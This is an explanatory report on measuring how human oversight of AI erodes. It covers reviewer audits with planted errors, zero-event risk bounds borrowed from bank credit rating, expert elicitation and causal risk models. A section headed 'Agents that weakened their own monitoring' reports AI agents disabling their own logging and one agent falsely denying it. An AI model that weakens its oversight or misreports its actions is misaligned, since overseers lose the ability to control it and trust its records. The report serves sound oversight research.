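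More accurate AI can further erode human oversight. Each of the insurer's reviewers now handles 24,000 drafts a year. If the error rate falls from one draft in 20 to one in 2,000, the number of wrong drafts each reviewer receives falls from about five every working day to one a month. Claimants are much better off, but the reviewer gets almost no practice at finding mistakes and has good reason to expect the next draft to be fine.

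Users of AI agents may also be tempted to approve actions without checking them. An agent may ask permission before it deletes a file or sends an email, and some tools let users approve whole classes of action in advance. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because users should approve most of what a good agent proposes. The share of actions that users approve without opening the affected file would be more useful, although some users may sensibly let the agent work and check the result afterwards.

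In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the workplace. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe risks, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

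In some of the worst cases, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word across dozens of exchanges. A few who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who sends feedback.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A rater therefore shouldn't use satisfaction as evidence of healthy oversight, because people may enjoy handing over decisions they would later wish they had made themselves.

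### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Companies oversee AI agents partly through software that records and checks what the agents do. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken that monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

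Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and nobody can count the cases that the monitoring missed. The two cases matter to a rater mainly because review times, approvals and reversals all come from computer logs. If an agent can switch off part of the logging, the logs may show nothing unusual during a serious failure. At least some of the evidence should come from tests that the agents cannot alter.

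### Why adoption figures are not enough

AI use is much easier to count than oversight. *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, is a public website that collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such indicators don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they couldn't have built before.

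Loss of skill has the same ambiguity. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They do not count this as disempowerment, because those people can still see where they are and go where they want.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) contains a formula that helps to separate the cases:

disempowerment = what a person could achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the AI's advice

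Both terms use the person's original goals. If someone could achieve 60 alone and achieves 75 with advice, the result is 60 − 75 = −15, which means the advice helps. But the paper also models what people can still secure by their own choices, which declines as the AI's influence over them grows. If that falls from 60 to 40, the person is better off only while the advice stays good. Two people who use AI equally often could therefore be in very different positions.

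In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues warn that researchers often reduce power to a single number, or to resources such as money. A headcount of reviewers would be a measure of this kind. It would have shown no change at the insurer, which had ten reviewers working the same hours throughout.

### Tests of whether people could still step in

The most direct way to test reviewers is for an auditor to add wrong drafts, say 100, to the ordinary files and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they caught 80 in the first year and 20 in the fourth. That fall is far too large to be chance, although a fall from 80 to 72 could easily be. The auditor should also count how many correct drafts the reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

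Planted errors make reversal rates much more informative. Suppose the reviewers overturn 1% of the 240,000 drafts, and every draft they overturn is wrong. Without planted errors, that rate could reflect either a good system with careful reviewers or a poor system with inattentive ones.

| | Reviewers catch 80% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overturned | 2,400 | 2,400 |
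| Wrong drafts in total | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong drafts sent to customers | 600 | 9,600 |

This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. They may be easier, because auditors plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that reviewers may correctly spot a problem, but their organisation may be slow to respond or may fear legal liability if it admits the mistake. A thorough test would therefore follow each planted error until someone had corrected it.

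A rater should also ask how long the organisation would take to resume work without AI, and at what cost. If settling a claim by hand takes two hours, the insurer's 240,000 claims a year would need 480,000 hours of work. Its ten reviewers have 16,000 hours, enough for about 3% of the claims, and the company would need 300 people to settle them all. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their ability to restore human decision-making. A practical method is to switch the AI off for a day, preferably without warning, and count how many claims the staff settle correctly.

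The last test is the share of past decisions that a person could still overturn. That person needs the authority to reopen the case and enough evidence to judge it, and the company must still be able to put the harm right. Suppose customers have a year to appeal, but the insurer deletes their photographs after 90 days. Customers could still appeal decisions between 90 days and a year old, but no reviewer could check the damage. Some harms also become permanent before the deadline, for instance if a family sells its house because it can't afford the repairs.

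According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators applying European law do not accept a token human review of automated decisions that significantly affect people. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

### Candidate indicators

Some of these indicators are already available from ordinary records, while others require a deliberate test.

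| Indicator | What it measures | Do data exist? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | How widely people use AI | Yes, from surveys and usage records | It rises with helpful and harmful uses alike |
| Membership of decisive coalitions | Whether people can settle a matter without AI | Analysts can work it out where voting rules are clear | It can miss agenda control and vetoes that nobody uses |
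| Time spent on each review | The opportunity to check | Usually in company logs | Better tools can also shorten reviews |
| Reversal rate | How often people overrule AI | Usually in company logs | It falls if the AI improves or if reviewers stop looking |
| Agent actions approved without review | Users' reliance on agents | Partly, in the records of companies that run agents | Users may check the results afterwards |
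| Planted errors caught | Reviewers' ability and attention | Only where someone runs the test | Auditors plant familiar errors, and reviewers may learn to recognise them |
| Performance without AI | Remaining skill | Yes for colonoscopy, with mixed results | The skill may no longer matter |
| Time and cost to resume work without AI | Ability to manage if the AI fails | Only where organisations run drills | Staff may prepare for an announced drill |
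| Share of past decisions a person could still overturn | Whether mistakes are reversible | It would need an audit of case files | A right to appeal may exist only on paper |
| Cases of agents weakening their monitoring | Reliability of the records | A few disclosures by developers | More reports may reflect better detection, and undetected cases are missing |

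## What can be inferred when the event has never been recorded?

Indicators of human oversight can show whether people still check AI systems, but they do not give the probability of a serious failure. If no such failure has happened, nobody can estimate that probability by counting past failures. Banks have the same difficulty with loans to governments, other banks and large projects, because these borrowers can go many years without a default. If a bank estimated the risk from those years alone, it would put the chance of default at zero and treat the loans as riskless.

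The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has a rule for such loans in *SS11/13*, which covers rating systems under which a bank has seen 20 or fewer defaults and has no reliable outside data. The PRA expects the bank to work out which default rates are statistically compatible with its record and use the highest. A newer PRA statement, *SS4/24* (2024), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

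### The zero-event bound

Suppose that two of the ten AI developers imagined earlier have worked for ten years and the other eight for five, and that none has caused a catastrophe. Together they have 20 + 40 = 60 developer-years. If every developer has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 60 developer-years is (1 − p)^60.

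At p = 10%, that chance is only 0.2%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At p = 1%, it is 55%, and the clean record is unremarkable. The zero-event bound is the highest p still compatible with the record at a chosen confidence c. To find it for n years, set the chance of a clean record equal to 1 − c and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 60 years at 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.87% a year. At 50% confidence it is 1.15%.

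The 95% means that if the true rate were 4.87% or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 4.87%.

The rule of three approximates the 95% bound as 3/n, which gives 5% for 60 years. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

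Sixty developer-years without an event are little evidence by the standards of credit ratings. Companies that S&P rates B default at an average rate of 2.93% a year, and a group of them would have no defaults in 60 company-years about 17% of the time. To lower the 95% upper bound to the BBB average of 0.14% a year, the ten developers would need about 2,140 developer-years without an event, or 214 years each.

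*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding rule-of-three bounds for separate events produces more pessimism than the 95% level implies. Suppose a rater uses the same 60 years to bound the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack and the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Each bound is 4.87%, and together they add up to 9.7%. But neither event has happened in those years, so the bound on the chance of at least one of them is still 4.87%.

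### Keeping the grades in order

Dividing a short record between several grades can make the best developers look the most dangerous simply because they have the fewest years. Suppose 10 of the 60 developer-years belong to developers with the best grade, A, 20 to those with B and 30 to those with C. If the rater calculates each grade's bound from that grade's own years, the bound is 26% for A, 14% for B and 9.5% for C.

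Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, avoid this with a method they call most prudent estimation. They assume that the grades are in the right order, so A cannot be riskier than B or C. A's rate can therefore be at most equal to theirs, and they calculate its upper bound from all 60 years of data. They calculate B's bound from the years for B and C, and C's from its own years alone.

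| Grade | Own years | Years used | Bound at 95% | Bound at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| B | 20 | 50 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| C | 30 | 30 | 9.5% | 2.3% |

The bounds now rise from A to C, but only because the rater assumed that order and used fewer years for each worse grade. The record contains no evidence that A is safer than C. Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that without any defaults, the data cannot reliably show how much riskier one grade is than the next. Readers of a published rating scale could easily mistake these percentages for measurements.

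Pooling also means that a failure in a weak grade raises the bound for stronger ones. Pluto and Tasche's example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C. If nobody defaults in a year, A's 95% bound is 0.37%. If two B borrowers and one C borrower default, it rises to 0.97%, even though no A borrower has defaulted. Pooling would be reasonable for AI developers that use similar methods, since a catastrophe at one would be evidence of higher risk at the others.

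Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels but say the choice should reflect the consequences of setting the rate too low. That supports a higher confidence level for harm that might be irreversible.

*Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) calls the method widely used. However, the PRA's *PS9/24* describes proposals to restrict banks' use of their own models for loans with few defaults.

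### When borrowers fail together

A recession hurts many borrowers at once, so their defaults are not independent. Pluto and Tasche represent this by giving each borrower a yearly score with a shared part and an individual part:

score = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

S is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold, set so that the average default rate is p. The higher the correlation ρ, the more the score depends on the economy. The model calculates the chance of a clean record in each possible state of the economy, then averages those chances, weighted by how likely each state is.

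In this model, a year without defaults is weaker evidence that the borrowers are sound, because a good economy may also explain it. Setting ρ at 12%, the lowest value for companies in the international bank rules of the time, raises the 95% bound in the example without defaults from 0.37% to 1.31% for A and from 0.99% to 2.78% for C.

The choice of the default correlation, ρ, can matter more than the data. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, considers 1,000 borrowers with one default. The 90% upper bound on the probability of default is 0.39% if defaults are independent, 1.94% if ρ is 18% and 2.91% if ρ is 24%. Both correlations come from the bank rules, and Tasche sees no convincing reason to prefer them to other values.

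### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods avoid the choice of a confidence level. The rater starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before seeing the record, and then updates it. A beta distribution is a convenient prior. Its two parameters, a and b, act like an earlier record of a events in a + b years. After n more years without an event, the average rate is:

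a / (a + b + n)

The optimist and the pessimist in this table are invented.

| Prior | a | b | Average rate before | Average rate after 60 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Uniform prior | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Optimist's prior | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Pessimist's prior | 5 | 45 | 10% | 4.5% |

Statisticians often use the first two priors to avoid favouring any particular answer, yet one result is twice the other. The optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of more than seventy, even though both are based on the same 60-year record.

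A rater cannot avoid choosing a prior by using the zero-event bound. Tasche proves that, for independent defaults, the bound matches the Bayesian answer under a prior weighted towards high default rates.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for basing the prior on whatever real knowledge exists. In their example, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new dye for medical scans, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of bad reactions. But the old dye harmed about 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that experience gives an average of 0.022% for the new one. Advanced AI has no older, well-understood version to use in this way, so a prior for AI catastrophe would depend heavily on expert judgment.

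Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious estimate can lead to a less cautious conclusion. A screening test for rare disorders had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. Using the rule of three, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3 in 13,000, they calculated that her chance of having the disorder was below 2%. Using their best estimate of the rate, which was lower, they calculated a chance of about 5%. An AI developer who applied the rule of three to a monitor that has never raised a false alarm could likewise dismiss its first warning too readily.

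### Harm that takes five years to appear

These calculations assume that people would know by now if a developer had caused a catastrophe in some past year. Suppose instead that a developer's mistake takes five years to cause visible harm. The eight newer developers have been working for only five years, so none of their years is old enough to count. Only the first five years of each of the two older developers count, 10 years in total, and the 95% bound rises from 4.9% to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

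In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) make a similar subtraction. In one of their models, humans need a fixed time before they can study their own past. Anyone who asks about extinction must already have survived that long, so only the time beyond it is evidence of safety. They consider a fixed time implausible, and the delay before AI harm would probably vary too. If half of all failures became known immediately and half after five years, the bound for the 60 developer-years would be about 8%.

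Some failures might never enter the record. The PRA asks banks to consider whether they have under-recorded defaults, and a gradual loss of oversight would be harder to record than a default. If experts recognised only half of the failures, the bound would roughly double.

### Shared methods and stronger systems

AI developers copy one another's training methods, so one hidden flaw could affect many of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, deals with a similar problem in safety tests, where many of the prompts resemble each other. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

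effective number of observations = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average size of a group of related observations, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The 60 developer-years fall in ten calendar years, so m is 6. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to 40 independent developer-years and the bound is about 7%. If ρ is 1, either every developer fails in a given year or none does, so there are only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. If harm also takes five years to appear, only five of those ten observations remain and the bound is 45%.

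Kaur says that putting this effective number into the bound is a rough approximation. A rater would also have to guess ρ, because a record without failures cannot show whether failures tend to occur together.

Outcomes in different years may also be correlated. When Pluto and Tasche extend their correlated example from one year without defaults to five, the 95% bound for grade A falls from 1.31% to 0.16%. They assume that economic conditions five years apart are almost unrelated, whereas a flaw in an AI training method could easily persist from one generation of models to the next.

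Even a very long record may not apply to new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from the 200,000 years or more that humans have existed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. This bound does not cover dangers that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. If a risk changes over time, the bound limits only its past average.

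*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of human control over AI as a risk that rises with capability. If, for illustration, each developer's risk doubles every year, most of the risk in the 60 developer-years falls in the last two calendar years. The 95% bound is then about 14% for a developer in the latest year and 26% for a developer in the following year. Safety research might instead make newer systems less dangerous than older ones, but according to the paper, nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk.

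Delay makes the problem of rising capability much worse, because only the years with the weakest systems are old enough for harm to have appeared. In the doubling example, the first five calendar years account for less than 1% of the total risk, so a rater could learn almost nothing about today's systems from the absence of losses in those years.

### Can tests replace years?

Tests provide observations much faster than waiting does. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it places no limit on harm in real use without some reason to think that real use resembles the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that audits of AI agents do not check the assumptions needed to apply a clean result to new conditions.

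A newer method, described in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), bounds the chance of encountering a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. In a trial on records of AI agents' behaviour, which contained 538 kinds of failure, its bound was tighter than those from an older statistical method. The bound stays valid however often someone checks the results, which would suit a rater who updates a rating as evidence arrives. It does not measure how harmful a new kind of failure would be, and a short test cannot reveal harm that takes years to develop.

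### How much reassurance a clean record can give

Even if an event has never been recorded, its absence can be evidence against the highest risk estimates. If harm appears quickly and the years are independent, 60 years without the event are about 300 times as likely at a yearly risk of 1% as at 10%. The same record is much less useful for choosing between low risks. Someone who thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.5% equally likely beforehand should afterwards give 0.5% a probability of only about 57%.

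The bound therefore limits how much credit a rater should give a developer for having avoided catastrophe. For one developer with six years free of catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on yearly risk is 39%, even if harm would have appeared immediately. If that developer's safety rating implied a yearly risk of 0.1%, nearly all of the support for it would have to come from other evidence. The rater could show this by publishing the number of catastrophe-free years, the assumed delay and the resulting bound next to the grade.

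## How far can expert judgment and causal models fill the gap?

The zero-event bound sets an upper limit on a risk but doesn't estimate how far below that limit the risk lies. A rater can ask experts for that estimate, and can also build a causal model that breaks the harm into steps that are easier to judge than the whole.

### How to question experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then compare and discuss their answers. The discussion is only meant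 to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

A simple average gives the worst expert as much influence as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests the experts first. They answer seed questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers and they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

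These values create four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. If p is the expected share in each band, s is the actual share and N is the number of questions, the misfit is:

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts D into the calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score rewards narrow ranges. If r is the share of the plausible range that each band covers, it is:

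information = Σ p ln(p/r)

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives the same three values for every question.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Values given | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
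| Misfit D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.0021 |
| Share of the weight | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Ben's ranges are five times as informative as Ana's, but six of the ten answers fell outside them when only one should have, so he has almost no influence on the weighted average. Suppose the organiser then asks how likely it is that the home insurer would need more than six months to resume settling claims by hand. If Ana says 30% and Ben says 5%, the simple average is 17.5% and the weighted average is 29.7%.

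### Does weighting the experts help?

Experts need testing. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of those studies, but the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weighting.

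Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* offers a fairer test. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies when scored on the product of calibration and information. Their calibration was somewhat worse, but their ranges were narrow enough to give them the higher combined score. A safety rater might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, since a range that is too narrow could leave out a serious danger.

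Weighting helps more clearly when the aim is a single best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the average of the experts' medians as their baseline. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, then taking the median, improved predictions by 29%. With performance weights, the improvement over the baseline was 58%. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of the invasive fish in Lake Erie, found that performance weights lost some of their advantage on new questions but still beat equal weights.

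Seed questions about human oversight would be easy to write. For example, an organiser could ask what share of planted errors the reviewers at a particular company caught last year. But an expert who answers such questions well may not be able to judge what oversight will look like in 2045.

### Breaking the harm into steps

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes probabilistic risk assessment as a way to quantify both the likelihood and the severity of harm by analysing the pathways that lead to it. The chance of reaching the end of a pathway is the product of the chances of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened:

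P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

An invented model for the home insurer might contain these five steps in a given year.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| An update gives the claims system a new kind of serious error | 40% |
| Reviewers miss it | 50% |
| The company's auditors miss it too | 50% |
| It affects thousands of households before anyone notices | 20% |
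| The company can no longer put most of the harm right | 50% |

The product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% a year. The condition "given the earlier steps" greatly affects this result. Auditors might miss only 20% of errors in general, but an error that has fooled the reviewers is probably harder to spot, especially if both groups read the system's own summaries. A modeller who used 20% for the third step would get 0.4% a year.

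The rater can replace some of these guesses with measurements. An audit with planted errors would give direct evidence on the second step, and a review of old case files would help with the fifth.

Small uncertainties in each step can produce a very wide range for the total risk. Suppose each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true risk would be 2⁵ = 32 times higher, or 32%, if all five were too low by that factor, and 32 times lower, or about 0.03%, if all five were too high.

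Those are the extremes, and independent errors would partly cancel. If a factor of two covers 90% of the uncertainty in each step, the 90% range for the product is a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7, either way, which gives a risk between 0.2% and 4.7%. But the errors may well be correlated. An expert who trusts reviewers too much will probably trust auditors too much as well, and that moves the total towards the extremes.

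*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that the method is hard to apply to AI systems because they adapt to new settings and are difficult to inspect. Traditional assessments also tend to concentrate on technical failures, while an assessment of AI has to include wider effects on society. Gradual erosion also creates feedback, because reviewers miss more errors as they lose practice, and harm becomes harder to reverse as the company closes its manual desk. A chain with fixed probabilities would understate that trend, so the modeller would have to re-estimate the probability of each step for later years.

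### From test scores to estimates of harm

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored developers' safety frameworks, has led some of the most detailed attempts to apply these methods to AI. Its researchers wanted to turn benchmark results, which show what an AI model can do, into estimates of harm. They chose cyberattacks, which happen much faster than oversight erodes but have better data.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began by asking experts how likely a criminal gang would be to complete one step of an attack, creating working malware after it had already got into a large company's systems. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then considered five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking tests, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.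 For each puzzle, they estimated the gang's chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle its AI could solve.

The experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Seven people completed every question, but two of them had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. Participants said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

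The experts worked in two groups. For the second puzzle, final answers averaged 41.5% in group A and 27.7% in group B, which means group A thought AI added about 17 percentage points to the gang's chances and group B about 3. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware work is messier than a self-contained puzzle. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI.

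Discussion narrowed the range of estimates within each group but barely changed the gap between the groups. Anyone who had run only one group might have mistaken the members' agreement for evidence that they were right.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each model estimates the expected damage per year, first without AI and then with it, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

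The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in two rounds of estimates. The estimates covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, because it had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability.

The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers so that the person's general optimism or pessimism carries through the whole chain. Mixing experts within a run would wrongly treat their errors as if they cancelled out.

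For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times larger using the human experts' estimates than using the simulated experts'.

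The AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which removed the rare, very expensive outcomes and so lowered the average.

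The human experts were inconsistent too. One gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that critics could identify the specific steps they disagree with.

AI forecasters have improved since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the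 ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from luck.

Causal models need a harder kind of forecast, because every step after the first is conditional. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers in late 2026 still thought AI systems were behind the best human forecasters, and the systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. AI could make elicitation much cheaper, but a rater should still check a sample of its estimates against human ones. The case against relying on AI alone is stronger when the hazard is people's loss of oversight over AI.

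### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Very few studies have scored forecasts made decades in advance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that people may have stopped measuring the relevant quantity by the forecast date. A forecast that "oversight will weaken by 2045" would have both problems.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses an unusually good set of expert forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All of the forecast periods had ended by 2022.

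Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. This suggests testing experts on AI oversight with one-year forecasts. If they cannot beat well-informed outsiders on those, a rater has little reason to trust their twenty-year forecasts.

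The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. The samples were small, the experts were rushed and the probability scale was flawed. The researchers also chose events that were uncommon but not extremely rare, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. An unprecedented hazard would probably be harder to predict.

People also tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. A constant yearly risk of 1% comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent, but some people give 1% for the century too. A rater can check for this mistake by asking experts about several periods. An expert who gives a 10% chance over 5 years should give about 41% over 25, or have a reason to expect the risk to change.

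### Have experts underestimated AI?

Experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that level in 2025.

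The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not simply underestimate all change. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

Forecasters who were more accurate on these short-run questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100. Using seed questions to weight experts on slow hazards might therefore favor good short-term forecasters without helping to settle the long-term disagreement.

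More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Forecasts about mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, a commentator who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, also notes that most forecasters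 were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. That matters for oversight, which depends on how people and organisations use AI as well as on what AI can do.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted extremely rapid progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Overall, the evidence still supports moving most expert forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but it doesn't show how far to move forecasts of harm.

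### What experts say about catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophe vary greatly depending on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its expert panel's views from May and June 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the December 2024 survey of AI researchers.

| Outcome | Who answered | Median estimate |
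|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Expert panel | 62% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | Expert panel | 2% |
| The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Expert panel | 10% |
| At least two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Expert panel | About 25% |
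| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 10% |

The last row comes closest to the erosion of oversight, but it combines extinction with a world in which people survive without control. Regulators, inspectors and raters would need to respond to those two outcomes very differently. The researchers also disagreed more widely than the median shows. Their average answer was 18%, and about a quarter of them gave 25% or more. The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier. Only 10% of the people invited had replied.

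Wording can matter more than the choice of experts. Portfolio reports that the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 56 years.

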